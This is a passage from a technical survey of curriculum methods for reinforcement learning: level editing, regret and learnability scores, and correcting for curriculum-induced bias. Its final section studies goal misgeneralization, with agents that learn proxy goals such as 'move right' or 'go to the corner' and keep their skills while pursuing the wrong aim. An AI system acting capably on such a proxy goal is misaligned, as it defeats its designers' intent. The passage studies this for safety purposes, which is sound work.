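| Version | Change | Student's result | What ACCEL does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An empty room | Reaches the goal in some attempts | Keeps it for training |
| 2 | Version 1 with a short wall in front of the goal | Sometimes finds the way round | Keeps it |
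| 3 | Version 2 with an extra wall in a far corner | Always succeeds, having mastered version 2 | Discards it |
| 4 | Version 2 with a longer wall and one gap | Occasionally finds the gap | Keeps it |
| 5 | Version 4 with the gap closed | Never succeeds, and expects no reward | Discards it |

Parker-Holder and colleagues traced an actual maze through 63 generations of edits and used versions of it to test copies of the student saved after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 updates. All four copies could solve the maze at generation 27, but only the two most recent did well at generation 63.

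Editing also produces mazes that look alike at the start but need different routes. In three edited versions of one maze, the student's first view was similar, but the left path led to the goal in some and was blocked in another. A student can't solve all three by memorising one turn, so it has to explore.

The table compares ACCEL with the random methods. The maze results are average success rates on 12 test mazes, from five runs of 20,000 updates. The results for the two-legged walker are average returns on six kinds of terrain, from ten runs of 30,000 updates.

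| Test | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | ACCEL, starting from random levels | ACCEL, starting from simple levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 62% | 71% | 88% | 90% |
| Walker | 61 | 103 | 141 | 203 |

Starting from simple levels made little difference in the mazes but a large difference for the walker. This approach requires the designer to know which levels are simple. In a separate maze test, Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced the edited levels with the same number of extra random ones, and the success rate fell from 79% to 58%. This suggests the gain comes from editing, not just from trying more levels.

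On much larger mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, ACCEL agents succeeded in 53% of attempts and robust PLR agents in 25%. At 101 by 101 tiles, the figures were only 8% and 4%.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also compared ACCEL with POET, an earlier method that evolves terrains together with a population of specialist walkers. ACCEL generated terrains in POET's hardest category with less than 0.5% of the simulation steps that POET used. But on six types of terrain from the POET experiments, ACCEL's agents had average success rates between 0% and 12%. This test was harder than POET's own because each attempt used a new random version of the terrain.

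Editing can let the descendants of a few levels take over the buffer. In a small grid with lava, this happened more with a smaller buffer and no new random levels, and the agents did worse on test levels. The experiment changed both settings at once, so we can't separate their effects.

### Waiting until the student masters a level

ACCEL edits a level as soon as the student has trained on it, whether or not the student has learned to solve it. PATH, which Liu and Chen introduced in 2026, waits until the student has learned to solve a level before moving on to a harder one. It trains the student along many paths at once through a network of levels, where each arrow leads to a slightly harder level.

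In the first phase, PATH follows random paths. The student moves to the next level on a path when its average return reaches a set threshold. If the student doesn't reach the threshold after a set number of tries, PATH drops the path and starts a new one, so a maze with no route to the goal can't delay training for long.

After a set number of paths have ended, PATH trains more often on levels with high estimated regret, and when the student masters one, it adds several of that level's successors. Liu and Chen argue that both this phase and the earlier phase of random paths are necessary. Random paths cover a lot of new ground early on but later mostly repeat it. Estimated regret is better at finding the remaining gaps, but early in training it is high for almost every level, so it gives little guidance.

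PATH's agents were reportedly more robust and generalised better than agents trained with domain randomization, PLR or ACCEL, both in MiniGrid and on the two-legged walker. The comparisons were mainly at equal numbers of policy updates. PATH needs a designer who can say which changes make a level harder, and it assumes that mastering one level makes the next quick to learn. This assumption is plausible when the next level adds walls or taller obstacles, but less so in a game with many unrelated skills.

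### Levels written as code

Random edits can only change what a designer has made a free parameter, so an editor that only changes walls can't add a tool to the agent's inventory or make an enemy weaker. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, first released in February 2026, introduces DiCode, a system that instead uses a language model to write each level as a Python program. DiCode trains agents for Craftax, a survival game in which they have to gather resources and make equipment before they can cope with the deeper floors.

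DiCode builds on earlier levels, much as ACCEL does:

1. It picks a parent level that the student solves at least half the time, and that has no variants yet or only ones that are still too hard. Among these, it favours levels with high learnability, p(1−p), where p is the solve rate.
2. The language model receives a description of the parent and the student's success rates, and describes a new level.
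3. It then writes the code, which can change the starting conditions, some of the game's rules and the goal.
4. If the code runs, the level enters training. A fixed 20% of training always takes place in the ordinary game.

In one early level, the student learned to make iron armour with workstations and resources provided nearby. Once the student did well, the language model wrote a version with a larger goal and without this help.

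The researchers trained agents for 2 billion steps, with eight runs per method, and tested them on 1,024 new worlds. Agents trained with DiCode had an average return of 48.6, compared with 41.6 for the best alternative. They made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative. They also defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, which agents trained with the other methods essentially never did.

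The best alternative to DiCode was ordinary training with no curriculum, so PLR and the other curricula didn't help. But those methods could choose only the random seed, which sets the terrain, while DiCode could also change rules and equipment. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the new teacher from the effect of a much larger Θ.

Further tests, with five runs each, help separate the two. When the language model had the same freedom but no information about the student or the parent level, the return was 41.1, no better than without a curriculum. When it had the information but could change only the goal, the return was 42.8, so DiCode seems to need both the freedom and the information. Choosing parent levels at random lowered the return only to 46.4, but success against the gnome warrior fell to 0.6%. A smaller language model also lowered the return, to 44.4.

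DiCode can't go beyond what the game engine supports, and each new game needs its own interface for the generated code. The count of 2 billion steps also leaves out the language model's computation.

### When a curriculum teaches the wrong odds

All these methods change how often different levels appear, which can mislead the student about facts it can't observe. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this curriculum-induced covariate shift. Aleatoric uncertainty is the kind that more training can't remove, such as uncertainty about which arm of a T-shaped maze hides the goal.

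Suppose the goal is on the left in 80% of real levels, and the student earns 1 for choosing the correct arm and 0 otherwise. Always turning left earns 0.8 on average. But a student that always turns left has regret only when the goal is on the right, so a regret-based teacher will replay those levels. If the student switches to always turning right, the teacher will replay levels with the goal on the left. They reach equilibrium only when the teacher puts the goal on each side half the time and the student picks an arm at random, which earns an average of 0.5 on the real levels.

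If the rewards differ, the wrong odds can even reverse the best decision. Suppose the goal is worth 1 on the left and 2 on the right:

| How often the goal is on the left | Average for always turning left | Average for always turning right |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in reality | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 50%, as in the curriculum | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Turning left is better when the probability of a goal on the left is above 2 ÷ (1 + 2), or about 67%. The real probability is above this threshold, but the probability in the curriculum is below it, so the student learns to turn right and earns half the reward it could.

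The problem remains even if the student gets an imperfect clue. Suppose both arms are worth 1 again, and a sign that is correct 70% of the time points right. In reality, the probability that the goal is on the left is still (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%. Under the curriculum's odds, that probability is 30%, so the student learns to follow the sign and turn right when it should turn left. If the student could see the goal, the odds wouldn't matter, as long as training included every level that can occur.

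The simplest correction is to let the teacher control everything except the hidden fact. In the T-maze, the teacher could choose the layout while the goal's side always follows the real 80–20 odds. This works in the T-maze, but it prevents the teacher from giving extra practice in rare conditions, such as invisible ice on a road.

Jiang and colleagues developed a second correction, SAMPLR, which leaves the teacher free to choose levels and changes what the student learns from them. At each step, it does the following:

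1. It calculates how likely each possible value of the hidden fact is, using the real odds and what the student has observed so far.
2. It copies the current situation into a second simulator and redraws the hidden fact there with those probabilities.
3. It applies the student's action in the second simulator, and the student learns from the result.

In the T-maze, the teacher can still put the goal on the left in only half the levels. When the student chooses an arm, SAMPLR redraws the goal's side, placing it on the left 80% of the time overall and 63% of the time when the sign points right. The student therefore learns the best decision for the real odds. SAMPLR requires a simulator that can be reset to any state, and someone has to know the real odds or be able to estimate them.

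The researchers tested SAMPLR in a car-racing game with invisible ice. Under realistic conditions, about 6% of the track was icy on average. The table shows average scores on the Formula 1 tracks over 10 runs:

| Ice on the track | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with realistic ice | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
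| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

Both corrections worked equally well under realistic conditions, but SAMPLR did better on icier tracks because its teacher could give the student more practice on ice. Uncorrected robust PLR did worst everywhere. Its regret-based teacher used too little ice, although one might expect it to use too much and make the student overcautious. Dry tracks allow higher returns, which probably raised their estimated regret. SAMPLR was given the exact real odds of ice and a perfect model of the car's physics, an advantage that would be rare outside a simulation.

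## What makes a level worth training on?

PLR, ACCEL and similar methods train the student mostly on the levels with the highest scores. In theory the score should be regret, but calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return on each level. A short program can work this out for a grid maze by finding the shortest route, but nobody has such a program for most environments. Researchers therefore estimate regret, or score levels by something they can measure directly.

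### Two estimates of regret

Jiang and colleagues proposed the two most common estimates when they introduced robust PLR. Both use the same predictions of future reward as the original PLR score. In the formulas below, V(o_t) is the prediction at step t of an episode with T steps.

Positive value loss (PVL) measures how far the student exceeds its predicted return:

PVL = (1/T) × Σ_t max(0, Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) × δ_k), where δ_k = r_k + γV(o_{k+1}) − V(o_k)

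δ_k is the surprise at step k, which is the reward plus the new prediction minus the old one. The inner sum adds up the surprises from step t to the end of the episode. Later surprises count for less, at a rate that depends on the constant λ. PVL averages these sums over the episode and counts negative ones as zero. The original PLR score ignores the sign, so bad surprises raise it as much as good ones.

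Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the predictions with R_max, the highest return the student has ever achieved on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) × Σ_t (R_max − V(o_t))

Suppose three mazes each have a best possible return of 0.8. The reward arrives only at the end of an episode, the prediction stays the same throughout, and γ and λ are both 1.

| Maze | Student's returns | Predicted return | True regret | PVL | MaxMC |
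|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | Always 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Half-solved | 0.8 in half of attempts, otherwise 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Solvable but never solved | Always 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 |

PVL ranks the mastered maze first only because the prediction for it is too low. Both estimates rank the unsolved maze last, although its true regret is the highest. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* describes this as a flaw in both formulas. PVL ignores results that are worse than predicted, as results on hard levels tend to be, and MaxMC is high only if at least one attempt has gone well.

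### Do the estimates find useful levels?

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked what the estimates measure in practice. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot has to reach a goal without hitting a wall. The robot uses laser beams (lidar) to measure distances to its surroundings, and controls its speed and turning continuously. Each level is a map 11 metres square, with walls on up to 60% of its cells.

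They ran their best PLR student on random levels until they had collected 2,500, spread evenly over ten bands of solve rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the student on these levels again and compared each level's scores with its solve rate and its learnability, p(1−p).

MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and rose slightly with the solve rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that levels the student had mastered often ranked alongside levels it solved only sometimes.

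This analysis used one student, but a second measurement covered the levels that each method kept for training across whole runs with three seeds. SFL, in the last row, is Rutherford and colleagues' own method.

| Method and score | Mean solve rate | Median solve rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
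| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| SFL | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

The PLR and ACCEL students could already solve most of the levels they were practising on. The random levels that SFL selected from had a mean solve rate of 69%, though this was measured with a different student. Choosing levels by estimated regret may therefore produce easier training than choosing them at random.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the predictions cause the problem. The robot senses only part of the map, so it is hard to predict from one observation whether the attempt will succeed. Both estimates subtract a prediction from something else, so a bad prediction makes the score wrong too, as it did for the mastered maze in the example above.

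### Learnability

Learnability depends only on the solve rate p, so computing it requires no predictions. The table compares it with true regret on a solvable level where success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives 0, so regret is 1 − p.

| Solve rate p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability p(1−p) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Regret 1−p | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

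One argument for the formula p(1 − p) is that p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is how much the student could still improve, so their product is a rough estimate of the expected improvement. Tzannetos and colleagues had earlier shown that, in two simple learning settings, choosing the level with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at each step. The formula is also the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the student's results are.

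Regret and learnability differ most on a solvable level that the student has never solved. Such a level ranks highest by regret but lowest by learnability, tied with mazes that the student has mastered and mazes with no route to the goal.

Which ranking is better depends on whether the student can learn from failure. If the student is rewarded only for reaching the goal and never reaches it, training has nothing to reinforce, and time on that level is wasted until practice elsewhere makes a first success possible. If the student is also rewarded for getting closer, it can improve on a level it has never finished, so giving that level a score of zero is a mistake. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this objection for difficult settings that a better policy could still handle.

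A measured solve rate of zero can also be bad luck. A student that solves a level 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row.

### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues turned the formula into a training method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL). With their JaxNav settings it works as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels.
2. Run the current student on each for 2,000 steps, without training, and record its solve rate.
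3. Keep the 100 levels with the highest learnability.
4. Train the student for 50 updates on levels drawn from this set, then start again with new random levels.

In Minigrid, the familiar grid maze, half of the training levels came from the selected set and half were random.

Step 2 takes 10 million simulation steps, while the 50 updates that follow use about 6.6 million, so SFL needs roughly two and a half times as many steps as plain training. This added little time in JaxNav because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel on a GPU, and the scoring steps skip the slow part of training, which is working out how to change the network. A full run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for domain randomization and 84 for robust PLR. With a slow simulator, the extra steps could take up most of the run time.

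### Testing students on their worst levels

Researchers usually test students on a few hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues object that the choice of levels is arbitrary, and that such a test doesn't check the main claim of UED, that students cope even with their worst solvable levels. They proposed a test that uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst few per cent of cases:

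1. Generate 10,000 random levels, all of them solvable.
2. Run the trained student for 10 episodes on each.
3. Pick the α% of levels with the lowest solve rates. If α is 1, this gives 100 levels.
4. Run the student on these levels again and report its average success rate.

Some levels rank at the bottom only because the student was unlucky in its ten episodes, and the fresh attempts in the last step remove that bias. Each student is tested on its own worst levels, so a method can't do well just because the testers happened to pick levels that suit it. The levels still come from the random generator, so the test is in-distribution.

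Rutherford and colleagues compared SFL with domain randomization and several versions of PLR and ACCEL. In JaxNav with one robot, every method had a similar success rate over all 10,000 levels, but SFL did better on the worst ones. In Minigrid, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes, and SFL was again significantly better on the worst levels. SFL also did best with four robots sharing a map. It did best in XLand-Minigrid too, a grid world with XLand-style rules, where they compared it only with PLR and domain randomization. They trained 10 students per method in the first two environments and five in the others.

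SFL's advantage depended on how hard the levels were. On Minigrid levels with at most 30 walls instead of 60, all the methods performed about the same. In JaxNav, SFL kept its lead even with half as many obstacles, because steering around a few walls is already hard for the robot.

### Regret works when it is exact

In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues also tested an oracle, a method given information that is normally unavailable. It followed the same steps as SFL but scored levels by 1 − p and sampled only solvable ones. This score is very close to true regret, except that it ignores how quickly the robot arrives. Only the oracle matched SFL on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones.

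The oracle needed to know which levels were solvable. When it sampled from all levels, it performed poorly, because 1 − p is highest on unsolvable levels.

Swapping the scores between methods led to the same conclusion. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and SFL got worse when it used PVL instead of learnability. The older methods therefore seem to be limited by their scores rather than by the way they store and replay levels.

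The shape of the learnability curve matters less than leaving out levels the agent always or never solves. Rutherford and colleagues tried a score that treats every level with a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1 as equally good. It did worse than p(1−p) but beat all the regret-based methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. In JaxNav, moving the peak from a solve rate of 0.5 to 0.6 worked slightly better, while moving it to 0.99 worked badly. A score that was highest for rarely solved levels did as well as p(1−p) in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid.

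*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher et al., 2025) later reported a case where exact regret did better than learnability. The paper introduced NCC, a method that keeps a probability for each stored level and gradually raises the probabilities of high-scoring levels. An entropy bonus keeps the probability from concentrating on a single level. In Minigrid, where a program can compute true regret, NCC with regret clearly outperformed every other method on the CVaR test, including NCC with learnability. In XLand-Minigrid, where regret had to be estimated with PVL, NCC did much better with learnability.

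Monette and colleagues suggest that regret has an advantage on worst-case tests because it gives the student and the teacher exactly opposite aims. These opposite aims also allow them to prove, under some assumptions about the networks, that a simplified version of NCC reaches an approximate local optimum. Earlier guarantees only described what happens if training reaches an equilibrium. The proof doesn't cover learnability.

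### When regret can't be reduced

Even exact regret is a poor guide if no policy can remove it. Beukman and colleagues show this with their two identical-looking T-mazes, where a student can only guess, so it earns 0 on average when 1 is possible. Its regret is therefore 1.0 in both mazes, and training cannot bring the larger of the two regrets below that.

Suppose the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. A student that fails all of them has a regret of 0.9 on each, which is less than the 1.0 on the T-mazes. A teacher that maximises regret will therefore use each T-maze half the time and never choose an ordinary maze. The student could learn to solve the ordinary mazes, but it never trains on them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

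The student's policy satisfies minimax regret because its largest regret is as small as possible. A policy that guesses in the T-mazes and solves every ordinary maze also satisfies it. Minimax regret does not rank the second policy above the first, even though the second is more useful.

Experiments confirmed the problem. Students trained with robust PLR and exact regret practised almost entirely on T-mazes and did badly on ordinary mazes. A game with 64 levers is an extreme case. One lever earns 1 and the others earn −1, and the teacher can either show the student the correct lever or hide it. Hiding it multiplies the rewards by 10, so guessing earns −9.7 on average. Since the best possible reward is then 10, the regret is 19.7. When the correct lever is visible, the regret can't exceed 2. Students trained on the levels with the highest regret learned to guess, and kept failing when they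 could see the correct lever.

### Refining minimax regret

Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to solve the problem in rounds:

1. Find a minimax regret policy, and note which levels the teacher uses.
2. Fix what the policy does in every situation that can arise on those levels. A situation here means everything the student has observed and done so far in the episode.
3. Remove those levels. Among the policies that keep the fixed behaviour, find the one with the smallest largest regret on the levels that remain.
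4. Repeat until the teacher has used every level.

In the example, the first round settles how the student guesses in the T-mazes. Ordinary mazes look different, so the second round can train the student on them without changing how it guesses in the T-mazes.

The result is a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy. It keeps the original guarantee that its largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. Each further round leaves regret unchanged on the levels from earlier rounds and either lowers or maintains the largest regret on the remaining levels. The final policy may still do worse on those remaining levels than a policy trained only on them, because the behaviour fixed in earlier rounds can limit what it does there.

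The ReMiDi algorithm performed much better than robust PLR in experiments designed to cause stagnation. In the lever game, ReMiDi students always pulled the correct lever when they could see it, and did as well as anyone by guessing when they couldn't. In another test, the teacher could have simulated robots either walk or guess a hidden action. The table shows average returns for walking over 10 runs.

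| Robot | Robust PLR | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

ReMiDi is a proof of concept with several practical limits. It requires checking whether a situation could have arisen on an earlier level. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly in their test environments, but it is hard to do in a complex simulator. Each round is supposed to continue until training reaches equilibrium, which may never happen, so they run each round for a fixed time. The theory may also require as many rounds as there are levels, so they stop after a few. Their version uses a single network for all rounds, which only approximately preserves the behaviour from earlier rounds.

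They also acknowledge that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many existing benchmarks. It can't happen if one policy can do well on every level, and they expect it to matter less with rough estimates of regret than with exact regret. It should become more of a concern as estimates improve and environments get more complex.

### Scores for graded outcomes

Many tasks have no clear line between success and failure. Since learnability is the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, the obvious extension is the variance of the return. Monette and colleagues found that this alone doesn't work well, because in several environments returns also vary a lot on levels where the student does very poorly. Their version takes the standard deviation of the returns on a level and multiplies it by a bell curve centred on the average return across all levels:

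Score = σ_level × N(μ_level | μ, σ²)

Here μ_level and σ_level are the mean and standard deviation of the student's returns on the level, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the level means. Suppose μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2. Two levels have equally variable returns, but the student averages 0.5 on one and 0.1 on the other. The second level's mean is two standard deviations below μ, so its score is about 14% of the first level's.

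In Craftax, the survival game in which DiCode trained its agents, methods with this score outperformed PLR with MaxMC. But the formula assumes that levels near the student's average are the useful ones. If the student does badly on nearly all levels, even an average level may be too hard.

### A better estimate of regret

DEGen, the method that builds a maze while the student explores it, uses an estimate of regret called Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), which *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* introduced in January 2026. MNA looks for points where the student's prospects were good and then got worse. For a stretch of n steps starting at step t, it calculates:

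Drop = (the best prospect at any point in the stretch) − (the prospect at its end)

The prospect at a point is the reward the student has collected since step t plus the predicted reward still to come, discounted as usual. If the prospect goes from 0.3 to 0.7 and then down to 0.1, the drop is 0.6. A policy that could have earned 0.7 but ended up with 0.1 probably made a mistake. MNA averages the drops over stretches of different lengths and over all the steps in the episode. Levels that have never been solved score zero, because an over-optimistic prediction could otherwise give an impossible level a high score.

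The experiments on MNA used eight runs per method. In ordinary mazes, PLR and ACCEL both did better with MNA than with MaxMC or PVL. In mazes where a locked door can block the way, PLR did extremely badly with either of the older estimates, but PLR with MNA was the best of the replay methods. DEGen did better still but took about four times as long to train.

SFL did poorly in the locked-door mazes. The researchers suggest that the final outcome alone isn't informative enough when a small group of levels requires a much more complex policy. Such levels are also rare among random mazes, and a student that has never used a key will fail them every time, so their learnability is zero. MNA also gives never-solved levels zero, but it distinguishes between levels with the same solve rate.

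### How much does the student change?

A more direct approach is to measure what the student learns from a level. *PACE*, published in May 2026, does this by training a copy of the student on a level for one update and measuring how far the network's parameters move:

Score = (1/α) × ‖θ_new − θ_old‖²

In this formula, θ denotes the network's parameters, not a level, and α is the size of the learning step. The method discards the trial update after calculating the score.

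For a small update, the improvement in return is roughly the dot product of the change in the parameters and the gradient, which points in the direction of fastest improvement. If the update follows the gradient exactly with step size α, the change equals α times the gradient, so the improvement is roughly the squared length of the change divided by α.

PACE agents trained on MiniGrid for 30,000 updates, with 10 runs per method. Their interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, was 96.4% on 12 test mazes, compared with 80.8% for the best alternative. On mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than those in training, they succeeded in 72.3% of attempts. The difference was less clear in Craftax, where PACE scored 0.694 and the best alternative 0.618, because their confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

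The comparisons included domain randomization, PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL, but not SFL, so they don't show whether PACE is better than learnability. The derivation also describes a single step in exactly the right direction, but real updates come from a limited sample of attempts, and noise in that sample can move the parameters a long way. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) proposes another measure based on a network's parameters, and uses image tasks with controlled amounts of noise to test whether such a measure can distinguish noise from something learnable.

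### Learning progress

An older idea is to choose the levels on which the student's return has recently risen. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Li and Hutter, 2026) uses this idea to train a four-legged robot. It divides the training tasks into groups, such as ranges of walking speed, and defines a group's learning progress as its latest average return minus the previous one. The probability of choosing a group is proportional to e^(progress/β), so a smaller β more strongly favours the groups with the most progress. If three groups have made progress of 0.2, 0 and −0.1, and β is 0.1, their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%.

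In their first experiment, the robot had to walk at up to 4 metres per second, and the speeds were divided into eight ranges. Training began with slow speeds, moved on to faster ones, and returned to slow and medium speeds once progress at the highest speeds levelled off. This gave better results overall than uniform sampling, PLR, a hand-made curriculum and absolute learning progress, a variant that also favours tasks on which the student is getting worse. Li and colleagues report that absolute learning progress was too sensitive to random ups and downs, and that PLR's prediction errors barely distinguished one task from another. After training on a wider set of tasks, the policy controlled a real robot moving at 2.5 metres per second over stairs, slopes and gravel.

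The method needs few enough groups that each can be measured repeatedly. A student will almost never see the same random 13-by-13 maze twice, so a designer would have to group mazes by some feature, and the groups might not reflect what makes a maze hard.

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) shows that choosing the task with the most expected progress is the best strategy if all tasks are equally important, training on one doesn't immediately affect performance on the others, and it doesn't change how much the student can learn later. These conditions rarely hold. One network usually handles every task, so training on one can affect the others. And a task like collecting wood in a survival game is worth little in itself but makes many later tasks possible.

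Measured progress is also an imperfect guide to future progress. It can be noisy or out of date, and it gives no information about tasks on which the student has never succeeded. Pappalardo and colleagues tried to address this by asking a language model, before training, which tasks would help with others and which skills the student would need before attempting each one. In tests on 256 goals in Craftax where the aim was to learn one particular goal, the student made substantial progress on some goals where training guided by learning progress alone had achieved little or nothing. When all the goals counted equally, the benefit was modest for a student limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse learned behaviours as building blocks.

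### Choosing a score

The most direct comparison of scores comes from simulated driving. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) used PLR with seven scores to train a policy that controls every car in a traffic scene. The training scenes came from recordings of real traffic, in sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. No score was best at every size. MaxMC was the most reliable estimate of regret and among the best scores with 10,000 scenes. With 80,000, learnability did best, although a simple rule of choosing crowded scenes matched it.

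The original PLR score did worst with 1,000 scenes. A crash didn't end the episode in this simulator, so the crash penalty caused a large prediction error and raised the score of scenes with many crashes. Both the PLR score and PVL worked better with 10,000 scenes, probably because more varied experience improved the predictions. This fits Rutherford and colleagues' explanation for the failures in JaxNav.

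Late in training, when failures were rare, learnability pushed the curriculum towards scenes with few cars. This happened because Koprulu and colleagues defined p as the share of cars that reached their goals. One failure among two cars gives a p of 0.5 and a learnability of 0.25, while one failure among 20 gives a p of 0.95 and a learnability of only about 0.05.

The twin T-mazes test how a score handles chance. A student that guesses solves each maze half the time, so both get the maximum learnability of 0.25, although there is nothing left to learn. PACE could also overrate them, because training on one maze pushes the student to the left and training on the other pushes it back. Each update changes the parameters, but the student doesn't improve on the pair. Learning progress would handle this case better, because the average return on the pair stays at 0. Random rewards cause a similar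 problem for MaxMC, since one lucky episode can raise R_max to a return that no policy could reach consistently.

| Score | Suitable outcomes | Effect of chance | Cost of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact regret | Any | Can stay high when nothing more is learnable | Needs the best return on every level |
| PVL | Any, if predictions are good | Lucky results raise it | No extra attempts |
| MaxMC | Reward at the end of the episode | One lucky result can keep it high | No extra attempts, but needs a good past result |
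| Learnability | Success or failure | Highest for a coin flip | Several attempts per level |
| Monette and colleagues' version | Graded | Luck adds to the variation | Several attempts per level |
| MNA | Any with a clear definition of "solved" | Bad luck can look like a mistake | No extra attempts |
| PACE | Any | Noisy updates can raise it | One trial update per level |
| Learning progress | Any | Averages out over many attempts | Repeated measurements of each group |

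For a task with a clear goal, little randomness and a fast simulator, learnability is the best-supported choice, and exact regret is at least as good in the rare cases where a program can compute it. When each attempt takes a lot of time or compute, MNA and PACE look promising because they reuse the experience from training, but each has been tested in only one set of experiments. Learning progress suits problems with graded rewards and a small number of task groups, such as the walking robot.

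Designers can also combine scores. Koprulu and colleagues ranked scenes separately by MaxMC and by a stricter form of learnability that counts only safe arrivals, then sampled scenes by their average rank. Early in training, this did at least as well as either score alone.

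## Does varied training make an agent pursue the intended goal?

Varied training does not necessarily make an agent pursue the intended goal, because an agent can become good at new levels without learning what the designer wanted. Suppose a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The walls are different in every episode, but the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that learns "go to the corner" earns almost as much reward as one that learns "go to the cheese", however many layouts it sees. If the cheese is later somewhere else, the first mouse will still find its way through the maze efficiently, but it will go to the corner instead of the cheese.

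Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but acts as if it had a proxy goal, one that matched the intended goal in training. This differs from a misspecified reward, because an agent that exploits a badly written reward scores highly on it, whereas the mouse scores badly on a correct reward. It also differs from incompetence, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that it may be more dangerous. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

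### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels that varied in many ways but always had the coin at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The varied training hadn't taught them to seek the coin, because running to the end had always led to it.

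In a further test, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times that it got there. "Move right" describes this behaviour better than "go to the wall". The agent's policy and the network that predicts future reward during training had learned different proxies from the same experience. The prediction network gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values.

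Agents went for the coin much more often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could reach coins placed anywhere. Mazes required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese randomly within a region around one corner, agents kept relying on its location until the region was quite large.

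Varying the layout can't resolve every ambiguity about the goal. In another experiment, agents were trained in mazes where the target was always a yellow diagonal line in a random place. When they were then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was the wrong choice if the designer wanted them to seek lines, but nothing in training had distinguished that goal from seeking yellow objects.

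### Levels that separate the two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalised the problem in 2025 by classifying levels according to what happens if an agent pursues the proxy goal perfectly:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return for the true goal.

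A maze is non-distinguishing if the cheese is in the corner, or if walls seal the cheese off so that every policy earns nothing. Most other mazes are distinguishing.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. The worrying case is α close to 0 and β close to 1. Let U(π, Λ) be the average true return of policy π when levels come from distribution Λ. Training may stop once it is within ε of the optimum.

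Theorem 1 is about training for the highest average return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both of these conditions:

U(π, Λ_train) ≥ max over π′ of U(π′, Λ_train) − ε

U(π, Λ_deploy) < max over π′ of U(π′, Λ_deploy) − βC

Theorem 2 is about minimax regret. If the largest regret of π over all levels is within ε of the lowest achievable, then:

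U(π, Λ_deploy) ≥ max over π′ of U(π′, Λ_deploy) − ε

Suppose 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, C is 0.8 and ε is 0.02. Consider a mouse that finds the corner perfectly and misses the cheese whenever it is elsewhere:

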